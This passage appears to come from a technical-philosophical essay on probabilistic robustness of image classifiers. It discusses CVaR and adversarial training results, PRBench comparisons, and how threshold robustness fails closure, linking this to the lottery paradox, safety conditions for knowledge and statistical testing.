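One can also try to bound the error rate by proof. PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example. It builds on verification methods that enclose a network's scores between linear functions of the input. Suppose such a method has proved that, for every allowed change, the score of the true label exceeds a rival's score by at least

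b + a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ,

where δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the individual pixel values. A worst-case proof has to assume that every term goes against the true label at once. A probabilistic proof only needs the sum to stay above −b with high probability, and for independent random changes the terms mostly cancel.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the difference is large. If all the coefficients have the same size a and the changes are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the worst case shifts the sum by 3,072 × aε, but the standard deviation of the sum is only 32 × aε. A margin of b = 200 × aε is therefore far too small for the worst case but more than six standard deviations wide against noise. The method's weakness is that its linear functions must hold for the whole network and can be very loose when it has many layers. A proof may then fail because the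 bound is poor, even though the classifier rarely errs.

### When nobody knows the noise

Sampling and proof both assume that the distribution of input changes is known. Wang and colleagues point out that assessors rarely know it, and that the usual uniform and normal distributions serve mainly as illustrations. They propose considering a set of distributions and reporting the lowest accuracy that any of them produces.

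If the set contains every distribution, the proposed measure provably equals worst-case robustness. For each allowed change, the set then includes a distribution that puts all its probability on that change. If the change fools the classifier, the error rate under that distribution is 100%, which no tolerance below 100% allows. Tolerating rare errors therefore makes sense only if there is some limit on how concentrated the probability can be.

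In practice, Wang and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of a few normal distributions over coarse patterns enlarged to the size of the picture. A small network is trained to find the mixture that most often causes the classifier to err. The figures below show the share of correctly classified pictures that kept their labels, for one CIFAR-10 classifier and changes of up to 16 brightness steps.

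| How the changes arise | Share that kept the right label |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Normal noise | 95.3% |
| Learned mixture | 76.3% |
| PGD attack (3 steps) | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks | 0.0% |

The learned mixture is still random noise within the same limit, but it causes about eight times as many errors as uniform noise. A robustness figure for random changes therefore means little without the distribution those changes were drawn from.

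Wang and colleagues' estimate of accuracy is conservative compared with the standard distributions, as they say, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. If the search stops early, the estimated accuracy is too high. Their own results contain a sign of this. They prove that the lowest accuracy under a distribution that adapts to each picture should be no higher than under a fixed one, because an adaptive distribution can do everything a fixed one can. But in a separate experiment, the fixed mixture reduced accuracy to 73.3%, and the adaptive one only to 84.2%. The adaptive search evidently missed distributions at least as harmful as the one the simpler search found.

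### Training on the worst few per cent

The simplest way to make a classifier more robust to noise is to add noise to the training pictures. The survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) reports experimental and theoretical support for this method. Noise training reduces the average loss over the changes to each picture, whereas adversarial training reduces the loss for the worst change an attack can find. Robey and colleagues designed an objective that falls between these two.

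Their starting point is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the changes. This ignores the worst changes as long as they are rare enough, but it is difficult to minimize. They therefore replace it with a quantity from finance, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the changes. For a loss L, it equals

the minimum over α of α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / ρ,

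where E is the average over random changes. The best α marks where the worst share begins. In training, the program draws some random changes to each picture, adjusts α in a few steps, and then adjusts the network to reduce the losses above α. Finding the best α is an easy optimization problem with a single valley, while finding the worst change to a picture is a hard one.

For example, suppose 100 changes to a picture are equally likely. Ninety give a loss of 0.1, nine give a loss of 1, and one gives a loss of 5. The average loss is 0.23 and the maximum is 5. With ρ at 10%, u is 0.1, because only ten changes give a larger loss. CVaR is the average loss over those ten, 1.4. With ρ at 1%, u is 1 and CVaR is 5.

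CVaR is never below u, and Robey and colleagues cite a proof that no convex upper bound is tighter. But CVaR still penalises errors within the tolerance. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the error rate e(x) is below ρ, the worst share ρ contains all the errors, so CVaR is e(x)/ρ, although it should be zero for an input within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the earlier classifier with spread errors has a CVaR of 0.5 at every input, while the one with concentrated errors has an average of 0.05. Minimising CVaR would therefore favour concentrated errors, although probabilistic accuracy at 10% favours the other classifier. This example is simplified, because actual training uses a smoother loss, but it shows that the training objective and the score can rank classifiers differently.

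At ρ = 1 the objective is the average loss, as in noise training. As ρ approaches zero, it approaches the *essential supremum*, the highest loss after ignoring any set of changes with probability zero. An isolated bad change has probability zero under uniform noise, so it would not count. For a continuous network, the essential supremum equals the maximum loss over all changes, because slight variations on a bad change are nearly as bad and together have a positive probability.

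In practice, training is further from the worst case because it uses only the changes it samples. In *PRBench*, the CVaR method samples 20 per picture, so errors with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever occur in training. Robey and colleagues found that smaller values of ρ improved accuracy under attack and reduced accuracy on clean pictures. But the CIFAR-10 network in their main results kept the right label on only 0.71% of attacked pictures.

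In 2022, the same network scored 88.6% on probabilistic accuracy at a tolerance of 1%, against 82.9% for the best competitor, an adversarially trained network. It classified 93.8% of clean pictures correctly. On MNIST, its lead in probabilistic accuracy was only 0.2 points (98.5% to 98.3%).

### What tolerance gains in learning

Robey and colleagues also prove two results about why tolerance should help, the first of which concerns accuracy. Suppose that each of two classes forms a round, normally distributed cloud of points, with centres at μ and −μ. The changes are uniform within a ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ, and the classifier must be linear, meaning it has a flat boundary. For any tolerance above zero and up to one half, the lowest achievable share of failing inputs exceeds the ordinary error of the best classifier by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, where d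 is the number of coordinates. If the tolerance is zero, the difference does not shrink.

A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the one that leads across the boundary, so a random change moves an input only slightly toward the boundary. An input farther than ε from the boundary is safe from every change of size up to ε. With 3,072 coordinates, a distance of about 4% of ε is enough if 1% of random changes may cause an error, and less than 9% of ε is enough if only one in a million may.

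Robey and colleagues present this as good news, since robustness no longer reduces accuracy. The requirement is also nearly redundant here. For every linear classifier in this setting, only the few inputs in a very thin band beside the boundary are classified correctly but fail the requirement, so the share of failing inputs is nearly the same as the ordinary error. The tolerance removes the conflict with accuracy because it removes most of what the requirement added to accuracy. The theorem also keeps the total length of a change fixed as d grows, whereas the experiments limit the change to each pixel, which lets the total length grow with the number of pixels.

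Their second result is that tolerance can reduce the number of training examples needed. For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), which is about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. With any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, a fixed number is enough, as in ordinary learning. The proof assumes that the noise has a density and covers the whole range of allowed changes. The advantage can grow without limit as ρ₀ shrinks, but each ρ₀ requires its own specially constructed family, so the result does not show that tolerance saves examples for neural networks.

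*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that a tolerance above zero does not by itself make robust learning as easy as ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, if a family of classifiers has finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce, then a learner with enough examples can pick the member that makes the fewest mistakes on them and do nearly as well as the best member. With probabilistic robustness at tolerance ρ, this guarantee fails for some such families when learning is *proper*, meaning that the learner has to pick its answer from the family.

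Proper learning becomes possible again for every family of finite VC dimension if the learner's failures at tolerance ρ only have to be nearly as few as those of the best member at a stricter tolerance ρ*. For example, the learner could be held to a tolerance of 2% and the best member to 1%. The proof replaces the abrupt threshold with a ramp. The loss is 0 for an input with an error rate up to 1%, then rises steadily to 1 at 2% and stays there. The ramp gives error rates of 1.99% and 2.01% almost the same loss, whereas an abrupt threshold at 2% gives them opposite results even though they can't be told apart with a sample of reasonable size.

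The two papers are compatible because one proves that tolerance helps for some families, while the other proves that it does not help enough for every family. For deployment, the ramp also suggests training and testing at a stricter tolerance than the application needs.

### Does adversarial training already suffice?

For *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks on seven image datasets. The training methods included ordinary training, noise training, CVaR, several forms of adversarial training, and a hybrid called AT-PR, from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025). AT-PR also trains on attacked images, but *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* explains that it looks for a wrongly classified change surrounded by the widest possible region of other wrongly classified changes. Correcting a wide region should lower the error rate more than correcting an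 isolated point. The implementation in *PRBench* approximates this search by running PGD from several starting points and choosing among five candidates.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mostly improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and does better than methods designed for it. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Much of this conclusion depends on which pictures they count. Robey and colleagues count a picture that the network misclassifies without any noise as a failure, whereas *PRBench* leaves such pictures out. Its figures therefore give the share of correctly classified pictures that pass, so a network with low accuracy is not penalized for the pictures it gets wrong.

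The following results are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. The columns for all pictures come from multiplying the reported share by clean accuracy. These figures are slightly too low because noise occasionally corrects a mistake. The larger noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four times the limit in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass at tolerance 1%, of correct pictures | Pass at tolerance 1%, of all pictures | Mean accuracy under larger noise, of correct pictures | Mean accuracy under larger noise, of all pictures |
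|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 68.3% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 95.5% | 82.4% |

Zhang and colleagues added KL-PGD, a variant in which the attack is designed to change the network's output as much as possible, whatever the true label. Among correctly classified pictures, the last three methods score clearly higher than the others. Among all pictures, noise training scores highest at the noise level used in training, and even ordinary training does better than standard adversarial training. Under the larger noise, adversarial training does better than noise training on both measures, though training with normal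 instead of uniform noise raises the last figure from 66.4% to 79.6%, level with PGD.

Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified pictures out of their count. They argue that a network that keeps repeating a mistake is not robust in any useful sense, and they quote a remark that the robustness of a misclassified picture should be zero. But scoring the picture as zero, as Robey and colleagues do, is different from leaving it out. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to measure how far one can rely on a correct output to persist, and it separates robustness from accuracy more cleanly. Someone choosing a network for deployment also needs to know how many outputs are correct.

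The pattern for all pictures is even clearer with ViT-L, the largest network in *PRBench*, which was pretrained on other pictures before it saw CIFAR-10. At a tolerance of 1%, 94.9% of all pictures pass after ordinary training, 96.0% after noise training and 86.5% after PGD training. Under the larger noise, the figures are 86.7%, 89.1% and 85.6% respectively. For this network, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points and brings no gain against random noise that would make up for it.

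PGD training still helps a great deal against attackers. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 network trained with PGD classifies 46.3% of pictures correctly, while the one trained with noise classifies none. Each pass through the training pictures takes 30 seconds with PGD training, which is longer than with noise training (3 seconds) but shorter than with CVaR (61) or AT-PR (160). PGD training also transfers less well to new pictures, with mean accuracy under noise 11.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 4.8 points for uniform noise training.

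*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents the most recent method, which draws harmful changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, and gives slightly less weight to those with extreme losses. On CIFAR-100, with a large network, accuracy under noise of scale 0.1 rose from 92.1% with PGD training to 92.3% with the new method. At scale 0.2 it rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, although an older adversarial method, MART, had reached 66.5%. Under a PGD attack, accuracy fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. Clean accuracy was about 50% with both PGD training and the new method, so the noise figures must again leave out pictures misclassified without noise.

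Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they state in terms of the distance between two probability distributions. When one writes out that distance, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

probability of a correct output ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss that an error can have).

For the loss they use, a wrong output has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average can be low only if errors are rare. But the way to improve this bound is to reduce the average loss under random noise, which is what noise training does. Their program reaches a different result because it replaces the weights in the derivation, which would take too much computation, with nearly equal ones. In their example setting, a picture with a loss of 10 has a weight only 1% below that of a picture with no loss. Their comparison includes six forms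 of adversarial training and AT-PR but omits noise training, the method that follows from their bound. Noise training is also the strongest method in *PRBench* at the training noise level when misclassified pictures are counted.

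## Whether robust claims can be combined

The scores in the previous section describe one classifier at a time, but a car acts on several outputs together, for example that a sign is a stop sign, that the road ahead is clear, and that the lane bends left. With a threshold below 1, each output can be robust even though their combination, or a claim that follows from it, is not.

It helps to separate three closure conditions.

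| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | □(φ ∧ ψ) → (□φ ∧ □ψ) | if a combination persists, each part persists |
| Joining | (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ) | if two behaviours persist, their combination persists |
| K-axiom | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | if φ persists, and "if φ then ψ" persists, then ψ persists |

Threshold robustness satisfies splitting but violates joining and the K-axiom. Hornischer shows both violations with three states, a, b and c. Each state gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of the others, and the threshold τ is 2/3. The behaviour p holds at a and b, and q holds only at a. The conditional "if p then q" fails only at b, where p holds and q does not.

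| Behaviour | Holds at | Weight from a | Persists at a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a, b | 3/4 | yes |
| if p then q | a, c | 3/4 | yes |
| q | a | 1/2 | no |

Each premise fails in a different nearby case, and q fails in both. The example also violates joining, since p and "if p then q" hold together only at a. Every state has enough self-weight for τ-coherence, so the condition that guaranteed Weak-factivity does not prevent these failures.

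Joining and the K-axiom are equivalent for any box, such as the threshold box, where the consequences of a single persisting behaviour also persist. Suppose joining holds, and φ and "if φ then ψ" both persist. Then their conjunction persists, and so does ψ, which follows from it. Conversely, suppose the K-axiom holds, and φ and ψ both persist. Since φ persists, so does its consequence "if ψ, then both φ and ψ". The K-axiom then implies that the conjunction of φ and ψ persists.

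The same failure occurs with two classifiers on the row of 100 inputs. Let the self-weight be 1/2 and τ be 2/3, as before, and add a second classifier whose only mistake is on input 23. At input 24, each classifier outputs p with a weight of 3/4, which is above τ, so each output persists. But among the inputs that carry weight there, both classifiers output p only at 24, which has a weight of 1/2, below τ. A system that acts when both classifiers output p is therefore not robust at input 24.

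A combination of behaviours fails only where at least one of them fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of their failure rates. Two behaviours that each hold on 99% of nearby cases hold together on at least 98%, and ten hold together on at least 90%. For 100 behaviours, this lower bound falls to 0% and so provides no guarantee.

### The lottery paradox

The same problem arises for rational acceptance, where the question is when a person who is only fairly confident of something may simply accept it. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, concerns a fair lottery in which exactly one ticket wins. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a person accepts every claim with a probability above 0.99. She accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. If she may join what she accepts, she must accept that they will all lose, although she also accepts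 that one will win. A higher threshold only means that the example requires more tickets. (Whether she also *knows* that a given ticket will lose is a separate question.)

Three principles conflict: high probability is enough to accept a claim, accepted claims may be combined, and a contradiction should not be accepted. Kyburg resolved the conflict by giving up the principle that accepted claims may be combined.

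The same problem can arise when a classifier reads a badly blurred digit. Suppose slight noise makes it output each of the ten digits equally often. "It does not output 0" holds on 90% of nearby cases, so it persists at a threshold of 2/3, as does the matching claim for each of the other nine digits. "It outputs one of the ten digits" also persists. These eleven behaviours cannot all occur together.

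The claims are consistent under the definition of □, because each correctly describes the weights and no single case has to satisfy them all. A problem arises if someone treats "robustly not a 7" as permission to rule out 7 in later reasoning, because the same rule would let her rule out every digit.

### A system with 100 components

Suppose that a system has 100 components, that each behaves as intended on 99% of nearby cases, and that they fail independently. The share of nearby cases on which all of them work is

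0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366.

If 100 components are each stable on 99% of nearby cases and fail independently, a system that needs all of them is stable on only about 37%. Without independence, the figure can range from 99%, if the components all fail on the same cases, to zero, if no two fail on the same case and their 1% shares together cover every case. The components' individual scores are therefore not enough to determine how robust the system is.

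One remedy is to divide the tolerance among the components. If each component fails on at most 0.01% of nearby cases, the whole system works on at least 99% of them, however the failures overlap. But confirming this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure for each component, instead of 300. It usually takes less work to treat "every component works" as a single behaviour and test the assembled system. About 300 trials without a failure are again enough, and there are no separate claims to combine. But the result covers only this combination of components, so replacing one means testing again.

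Some systems still work when some components fail. If ours can tolerate up to five failures, and the failures are independent, it works on 99.9% of nearby cases.

### What restoring closure would mean

Losing joining and the K-axiom does not prevent the impossibility result, because the proof of Theorem 2 only splits conjunctions.

Restoring joining, however, would bring back an older difficulty. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, every set of inputs counts as a behaviour, and □ satisfies both joining and splitting. Joining all the behaviours that persist at s then gives the smallest set of inputs that persists at s, called N(s). A behaviour persists at s exactly when it holds throughout N(s). So □ again means "in every nearby case", with N(s) as the nearby cases, and the chain argument applies wherever these sets link one input to the next.

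Anyone who wants joining together with some error must therefore place the errors outside N(s). The difficulty is to justify leaving them out.

### High probability that survives new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, presented in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), selects the cases by their probabilities. Hornischer suggests that it could provide another definition of robustness. In the theory's simplest form, a set of possible cases is *stable* if its probability stays above one half after one learns anything compatible with the set. A person chooses a stable set and believes whatever is true in every case in it.

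Suppose that cases a, b and c have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The set containing a and b is stable. Of all the evidence that doesn't rule out the set, learning that a is false lowers its probability the most, to 30/40, or 75%. Someone who believes whatever is true in both a and b can combine her beliefs, because if two claims are each true in both cases, so is their conjunction. She still tolerates some error, because her beliefs may be false in case c.

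A set with a probability below 1 is stable exactly when each of its members is more probable than all the excluded cases combined. This condition is hard to meet when the probability is spread evenly. In the lottery, all outcomes are equally probable, so no stable set excludes an outcome. The person therefore cannot believe that ticket 7 will lose, although it has a 99.9% chance of losing.

Leitgeb replies that stability depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes. If she distinguishes only "ticket 7 wins" from "ticket 7 loses", then "ticket 7 loses" is stable by itself, and she can believe it. For ticket 8 she needs a different division. Since only beliefs under the same division can be joined, she cannot combine these beliefs to conclude that every ticket will lose. The drawback is that what she may believe changes with the question she is asking.

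A more serious drawback for classifiers is that the theory can reduce to uniform robustness. Suppose there are finitely many nearby cases, their weight decreases with their distance from s, and cases at the same distance have the same weight. If a stable set excludes a case, all its members must be heavier than that case, and therefore closer to s. So every stable set consists of all the cases within some distance of s. If the weights also follow the same pattern around every input, that distance is the same everywhere, as in uniform robustness.

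On the row, with self-weights from just above 1/3 up to 1/2, the only stable set at input 50 contains inputs 49, 50 and 51, so the output p fails to persist at input 50 even for a perfect classifier. Above 1/2, input 50 is also a stable set by itself. If we choose the single-input set at every input, every behaviour is robust wherever it occurs. Unlike the threshold definition, this one therefore has no usable range between collapse and vacuity.

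A defender could again use a coarser division, and require only that a behaviour's weight stay high within each part, for example both by day and at night. Suppose that 90% of the nearby cases are in daylight and 10% at night, and that a classifier is right on 99% of the daylight cases and 79% of the night cases. It is right on 97% of cases overall, but at a threshold of 90% it fails the test at night. This is a sensible way to find concentrated errors, but it does not ensure that robust claims can be combined, because two behaviours can each pass by day and at night while their combination fails.

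### A million falling marbles

The same problem arises for knowledge if knowledge requires safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. On a common reading, a belief is safe if there is no close possible world in which the person holds it falsely. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, ask whether we can meet this condition and so know things about the future, if almost every future event has some chance of not happening.

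If joining holds for knowledge, a person who knows enough separate facts about the future can come to know their conjunction by deducing it, even though the conjunction may be very unlikely to be true. It seems wrong to say that she knows it. One could reject joining, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio have another argument that does not use closure.

Suppose that many people have each just dropped a marble, and each believes that it will land on the floor. According to quantum mechanics, each marble has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor instead. The argument has three premises:

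- People know something only if there is no close world in which they believe it falsely.
- If an event has a high chance of happening, it happens in some close world.
- Everyone in this situation can know where their own marble will land.

If each of three million independent marbles had a one-in-a-million chance of tunnelling, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would tunnel. So there is a close world in which somebody's marble tunnels, and that person does not know where it will land. But everyone is in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to deny knowledge to that person alone. If we deny it to everyone, then whether I know where my marble will land depends on how many other people have dropped theirs.

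The assumption is that each of the 100 components works in every close case. But the chance that at least one will fail is 63%, so the premise about high chances implies that at least one fails in some close case, which contradicts the assumption.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider allowing false belief in a small share of close worlds, which corresponds to a threshold below 1. This solves the problem of the marbles but gives up joining and the K-axiom, with awkward results for practical reasoning. For example, a person may know that it is raining and that she should take an umbrella if it is raining, and competently draw the conclusion, yet not know that she should take one.

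Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also consider judging closeness separately for each belief. The worlds close to my belief about my marble need not include any in which *my* marble tunnels, although other marbles may tunnel there. Every ordinary belief can then be safe. But the conjunction is a further belief with its own close worlds, so joining safe beliefs will probably fail to preserve safety here too. They regard this as a serious option and do not find the loss devastating. For the system, it would mean that each component and the assembled whole have their own nearby cases, which is another reason to test the whole.

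Finally, one can deny that every high-chance event happens in some close world. This preserves the principle that robust claims can be combined, but it is hard to believe. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, surely it could easily break down.

Risk can accumulate even when each inference has a single premise. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine someone who makes a million deductions in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is again about 63%. If a behaviour is threshold-robust, so is anything it logically entails. But if another network computes the consequence, that network's errors count as well.

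### Close is not the same as probable

Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, accepts a break between chance and closeness. He argues that safety has a modal structure, not a probabilistic one, and that it satisfies both factivity and closure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out his argument, which begins with two inferences in ordinary language:

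- Someone was shot, so she was not safe from being shot.
- Someone was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, so she was safe from being shot.

Both inferences seem valid. They are valid if "safe" means "at no risk", in the sense that the event happens in no close world, but not if it means "at small risk", because improbable things happen and small risks add up. The inferences correspond to Factivity and joining, the principles that a threshold puts in doubt.

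Williamson holds that deduction from many premises can extend a person's knowledge, provided that her basis for the conclusion includes her safe basis for each premise. He accepts that she may therefore know something that had very little chance of being true. For example, suppose I use "Lucky" as a name for whoever will in fact win a lottery. I can know in advance that Lucky will win, although the person I have named, like everyone else, has only a tiny chance.

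The example does not help much with the marbles, because I had no chance of being wrong, even though what I believe is improbable. As Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out about a case of this kind, if someone else had won, the name would have referred to that person and my belief would still have been true. By contrast, a person who believes that three million marbles will all land on the floor has a 95% chance of being wrong.

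Williamson (2014) has a better reply. He argues that people can know something even when their own evidence makes it very improbable that they know it, and that overlooking this makes failures of closure seem more plausible than they are. So the person with the long conjunction may know it, and we may be reluctant to say so only because her evidence makes it unlikely that she does.

That reply may defend closure for knowledge, but it does little to help someone deploying the system. If none of the likely failures counts as close, the 100 components are jointly robust in Williamson's sense, even though at least one will probably fail. His argument also depends on how people ordinarily use "safe". Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2019) note in *Varieties of Risk* that the probabilistic conception is orthodox in discussions of risk. An engineer who calls a system safe usually means that its risk is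 small, so she would want to know about the 63% chance that at least one component fails.

### What statistical tests do to closure

Statistical practice gives a different reason to doubt closure. Grote and colleagues think modal conditions for knowledge may help us understand robustness in machine learning, but they ask whether those conditions fit the best statistical methods. They cite Conor Mayo-Wilson's *Epistemic Closure in Science* (2018), which argues that a straightforward use of classical tests can violate closure.

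For example, researchers test whether a drug affects heart rate or blood pressure. The measured effect on heart rate is 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the effect on blood pressure is 0.2. A standard test at the 5% level detects an effect on heart rate, because 2.2 exceeds the cut-off of 1.96. A standard joint test for an effect on either quantity adds the squares of the two results, which gives 4.88, below its cut-off of 5.99. So the tests support the claim that the drug affects heart rate, but not the weaker claim that it affects heart rate or blood pressure.

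This is a worse failure than the loss of joining, because the weaker claim follows from a single premise. Threshold robustness never fails this way, since "φ or ψ" has at least as much weight as φ. The tests can fail this way because they limit how often a procedure finds an effect that is not there. They do not measure how probable a claim is, and the two tests are different procedures.

If good statistical practice is a source of knowledge, and this is good practice, then knowledge is not closed even under simple consequences. Each test keeps its stated error rate, but the tests give an odd pair of verdicts that researchers would not want to report together.

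Once the heart-rate test has found an effect, researchers can infer the weaker claim that the drug affects one quantity or the other without using the joint test, but this raises the error rate. Suppose that the drug affects neither quantity and that the tests' errors are independent. If researchers accept the weaker claim whenever either single test finds an effect, they will be wrong 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. To keep closure, they have to tolerate more error or use stricter tests.

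The problem grows with the number of tests. If 100 components each fail slightly more often than their tolerance allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing inspection anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. This risk is in addition to the failures that the tolerance permits. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes wrong approvals rarer but also rejects more components that are good enough.

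In *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, Mayo-Wilson (2024) identifies conditions under which researchers should not make such adjustments, and tentatively concludes that the criteria for judging multiple tests may not match the goals of scientists and the public. For components, the goal depends on their use. A buyer who needs one component cares about the error rate of its test, whereas a manufacturer who puts all 100 into one machine needs to limit the chance that any approval is wrong.

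## Allowing errors inside a guarantee that covers every nearby situation

A threshold tolerates errors by letting a behaviour fail in a few nearby cases, which is why robust claims could not be combined. One can instead require the behaviour to hold in *every* nearby case, but define the behaviour so that it allows some errors. Each nearby case is then a whole test set or distribution of inputs, and the classifier's error rate must stay below some bound on all of them.

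### A logic whose worlds are test sets

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, works this idea out in *statistical epistemic logic*. A possible world is a test set, that is, a collection of records that each consist of an input, its true label and the classifier's output. (An earlier version, *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019), used probability distributions over such records.)

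The logic has statements about single records, such as "the output is *panda*", and statements about test sets, such as "the output is *panda* in at least 95% of records". The logic's box operator, K, applies only to statements about test sets. Kφ holds at a test set if φ holds at every test set accessible from it.

A test set is accessible from another if an adversary could produce it by moving each input in the other by at most ε. The smallest ε for which this is possible is the *∞-Wasserstein distance* between the two test sets. Kawamoto doesn't assign probabilities to the accessible test sets, because we usually don't know how likely an adversary is to choose each one.

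His example comes from an experiment in which slight noise led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon. The simplest requirement would be that no alteration within ε ever has this effect. Kawamoto objects that this forbids even a negligible rate of error, and that it applies even when the altered picture no longer looks like a panda. He therefore allows an error rate δ (delta):

- Targeted robustness: K(panda ⊃ P≥1−δ(the output is not *gibbon*))
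- Non-targeted robustness: K(panda ⊃ P≥1−δ(the output is *panda*))

The sign ⊃ restricts a test set to the records that fit the condition before it, here the altered pictures that a person would still call a panda. P≥1−δ means "in a share of at least 1 − δ". Targeted robustness thus limits one particular error, and non-targeted robustness limits all errors on pandas, so the second implies the first. (In words, Kawamoto's definitions limit the probability of error on one given altered picture. For a deterministic program this probability is 0 or 1, so only the formulas, which count over a test set, leave room for error.)

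The share of pandas that a classifier recognizes is its *recall*, so non-targeted robustness is a guarantee about recall. Kawamoto points out that other measures can also go inside K. In a car that has to detect pedestrians, robust recall keeps the car from hitting them, and robust *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, keeps it from braking suddenly when no one is there.

To apply robust accuracy to the row of 100 inputs, let the test set contain each input once and let ε be one step. An adversary can move inputs 24 and 26 onto input 25, which raises the number of errors from one to three. Moving input 50 to 51 changes both the output and the true label, so the output is still correct. The requirement "accuracy is at least 97%" therefore holds in every accessible test set. It tolerates the isolated mistake and the correct change of output without any assumption about self-weight.

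However, the tolerance now applies to the share of inputs that have any error nearby. Since the adversary can move each input separately, robust accuracy of 97% means that at most 3% of the inputs have an error anywhere within ε. This is worst-case accuracy again, except that the true label may change with the picture. An input counts the same whether one alteration in a million causes an error or half of them do.

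A claim with K is also hard to check. Kawamoto notes that it covers too many test sets to go through in practice, whereas the time needed to check a claim about a single finite test set grows only in proportion to the set's size.

### Combining claims about error rates

Because K means "in every accessible test set", it is an ordinary modal operator that satisfies joining and the K-axiom. If every nearby test set has recall of at least 90%, and every nearby test set has precision of at least 90%, then every nearby test set has both properties, along with anything that follows from them.

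But joining combines statements about rates, not the outputs themselves, so closure now fails for the statement inside the box rather than for the box itself. Even if each of the 100 components works on at least 99% of every nearby test set, their errors can add up so that the whole system never works.

This is still an improvement, because the joined statement includes the error rates, and anyone reasoning from it can see that the errors may add up. Those errors are easier to forget when the threshold is built into the word "robust".

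### Collapse over distributions

Kawamoto applies K to one actual test set. Global robustness would add the stronger requirement that if accuracy is at least 95% in any situation, it is also at least 95% in every nearby situation. Hornischer's framework can express this requirement because a state may include the distribution of inputs the model receives in deployment. His chain argument also applies, since it requires only that the similarity relation be connected.

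We can measure how similar two distributions are by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of cases. It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose two distributions count as similar if this distance is at most 0.02. Then we can get from any distribution to any other in at most 50 steps, each between similar distributions, by replacing the first with the second two percentage points at a time.

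On the row, the classifier is 99% accurate when all inputs are equally likely. If we move 2% of the probability from other inputs to input 25, accuracy falls to 97%. A second move reduces it to 95% and a third to 93%. After the second move, the claim "accuracy is at least 95%" is true but not robust, because the third move makes it false.

If every distribution on the row is allowed, a classifier that is right on at least one input can pass only if it makes no mistakes at all. Its accuracy is 100% on a distribution that always supplies that input. A chain connects this distribution to one that always supplies any other input we choose, so accuracy must be at least 95% there too. With only one possible input, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so the classifier must be right on that input. Unlike in the original collapse, a perfect classifier can pass, because the behaviour now concerns correctness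 rather than a particular output. But the 95% requirement has become a 100% requirement.

### Requiring more here than nearby

The chain argument works because the conclusion of each step is the premise of the next. Making the premise stronger than the conclusion stops the chain. For example, if accuracy is at least 97% under the present distribution, then it is at least 95% under every distribution within 0.02 of that one.

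To derive this, let E be the set of cases on which the classifier is wrong, where a case is an input together with its true label. Let D be the present distribution and D′ a similar one. By the definition of total variation, D and D′ cannot differ by more than 0.02 in the probability they give to E. So

D′(E) ≤ D(E) + 0.02 ≤ 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

The next step also requires 97%, but we have only 95%. An accuracy of 99% is enough for two steps, but even 100% does not guarantee a third.

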